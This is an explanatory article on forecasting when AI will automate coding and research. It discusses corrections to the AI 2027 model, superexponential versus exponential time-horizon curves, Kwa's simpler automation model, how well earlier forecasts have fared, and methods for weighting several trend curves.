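The most consequential mistake that titotal found was a programming error. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between those points, the code gave a factor of 3.06 instead of the 1.87 that Lifland had intended. When titotal ran the model backwards, the results implied that AI had slowed research in earlier years. Correcting the error delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. This and other corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029.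 The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent.

The project still defends the superexponential curve, and now thinks it should have given it a probability above 45 per cent. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Lifland also expects horizons to double more easily as they get longer. He argues that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction, which help with many kinds of long task, while going from one minute to two depends more on separate pieces of specialised knowledge.

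These arguments make an eventual acceleration plausible but give little indication of when it would begin. The project considers it possible but unlikely that growth will stay close to exponential until horizons reach years. Lifland guesses that the effect becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. His estimates of the relative difficulty of different doublings implied a d of 0.93 for tasks of up to a few weeks and 0.7 for longer ones. The project's newer model uses a single median value of 0.92.

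### Revising the forecast

The newer model, from December 2025, also extends METR's trend, but it allows for slower growth in compute and staff as well as for AI's help with research. With Lifland's median settings, it puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, while the older model's superexponential version gave January 2027. AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

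| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI's help with research before full automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Including compute for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |
| New estimates, mostly of how fast the horizon grows | 1 year |

Two of the five years came from weaker feedback. In the older model, if AI doubled the pace of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, which ignores diminishing returns.

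Kokotajlo tested the effect of the curve with his own settings. Replacing the superexponential horizon with an exponential one delayed the forecast date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. But an exponential with a four-month doubling time gave 2030, so the assumed current pace mattered almost as much as the shape of the curve. He attributed the faster pace since 2024 mostly to reinforcement learning and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. In September 2026 the horizon was still doubling about every four months, but the period he gave for the slowdown runs until the end of 2027.

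In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing d alone can move the newer model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can determine d precisely, because the time horizon is too loosely defined. His alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not use the time horizon. In it, the share of research tasks that AI can do, f, rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, and people do the rest. This multiplies the productivity of research labour by 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at 50 per cent automation and 100 at 99 per cent.

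A forecast of rapid change doesn't require a superexponential curve. In Kwa's simulations, software efficiency grows subexponentially but still improves at least a thousandfold by 2035, and his median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032. He assumes that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly.

The date is less certain, because Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and its parameters are educated guesses. He also can't easily test it against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. But the model shows that much of the spread from 2028 to 2049 comes from using the time horizon as the measure of capability.

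### How earlier forecasts have fared

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario puts the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. This is only a rough guide, because the grade covers the scenario's early months and the scenario speeds up later. March 2027 was also earlier than the median forecasts of Kokotajlo (2028) and Lifland (2030), who co-wrote the scenario.

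Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also forecast human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade.

Forecasts that assumed slower progress have been wrong in the other direction. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally put human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and AI Futures Project reports that the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the compute needed, had a median of 2050.

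Experts surveyed also give late dates, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation. Rewording the question moved the date by 69 years, so few researchers can have held a consistent view of the curve.

AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts based on compute have a surprisingly good record, and cites three pioneers. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive by 2010, and later changed the date to 2040. But Moravec's first date has passed and the others haven't arrived, so this record shows only that some old forecasts still look plausible. The errors in *AI 2027* and the Full Takeoff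 Model are more informative, because their predictions can be compared with what happened.

### How far ahead to extend a trend

AI Futures Project suggests a rule of thumb based on Lindy's law, which is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If today is a random moment in the trend's life, the chance that a trend of age A lasts at least another B years is

A / (A + B)

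METR's horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. The trend is seven years old, which gives it a 78 per cent chance of lasting another two years and a 50 per cent chance of lasting until 2033. The four-month doubling time dates only from about 2024. It is two and a half years old, so it has a 56 per cent chance of lasting another two years and a 33 per cent chance of lasting another five.

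A forecaster can therefore reasonably use the recent pace for the next year or two, but should give growing weight to other rates after that. The rule doesn't account for causes, so specific evidence should override it. For example, data centres under construction are a better guide to compute in 2028 than the age of the compute trend.

It is easy to extrapolate a short trend too far, as AI revenue shows. At the end of 2025, leading AI companies were earning about 20 billion dollars a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, their annual revenue would reach 100 trillion dollars by the end of 2031, close to the output of the whole world economy. AI Futures Project gives this calculation some weight, but notes that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

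### Projecting the inputs separately

A forecaster who projects each input separately, instead of extending the horizon's trend, can include a known limit, such as the cash available for data centres. But the projections also have to account for how one input affects another.

Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency threefold, and the horizon doubles every four months. Compute growth then falls to twofold a year. If the horizon is a power of effective compute, the result depends on how efficiency responds:

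| Response of efficiency to slower compute growth | New doubling time of the horizon | Horizon after 24 months, from 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 months | 320 hours |
| Half of its growth depends on compute | 6.6 months | 200 hours |
| All of its growth depends on compute | 8 months | 130 hours |

Without the slowdown, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours. A forecaster who reduces compute growth but keeps efficiency on its old trend still gets a horizon about two and a half times as long as under Whitfill and colleagues' assumption.

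If AI's help with research already explains part of the recent pace of progress, a forecast that multiplies that pace by AI's current speed-up counts the same help twice. The forecast should add only the effect of further increases in that help.

Each connection in a model has parameters that someone has to guess, so more detail doesn't always improve a forecast. A forecast for 2028 needs to include spending on data centres and AI's help with research, but it can probably leave out robots building chip factories.

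### Giving weight to several curves

When several curves fit the data, a forecaster can assign a probability to each and work out the date it implies. If the four curves in the tables were equally likely, the chance of reaching a horizon of one working year would be 25 per cent within 24 months, 50 per cent within 30 and 75 per cent within 40. A real forecast should also leave some probability for a plateau and for curves that nobody has thought of.

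Averaging the horizons themselves doesn't work, because the accelerating curve dominates the result. After 36 months, the average across the four curves is about 15 million hours, and nearly all of it comes from that one curve. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth, uncertainty expands so fast that a mean or median may be of very little use to a decision-maker. Lifland's forecast for automated coding shows how wide the uncertainty can be. His median is mid-2032, but he gives a 10 per cent chance that it happens by mid-2027 and the same chance that it takes until after 2085.

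Part of that range allows for mistakes he hasn't found. He had made a similar allowance with the *AI 2027* model, choosing a median of 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and later thought the longer estimate looked better.

New measurements should change the weights, but slowly. Suppose METR measures a horizon of 130 hours after 12 months, with a margin of error as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The weight on the constant seven-month curve should then fall from 25 to about 12 per cent. The other three curves would each rise to between 28 and 30 per cent, even though their forecasts for two years later differ by a factor of more than 30,000.
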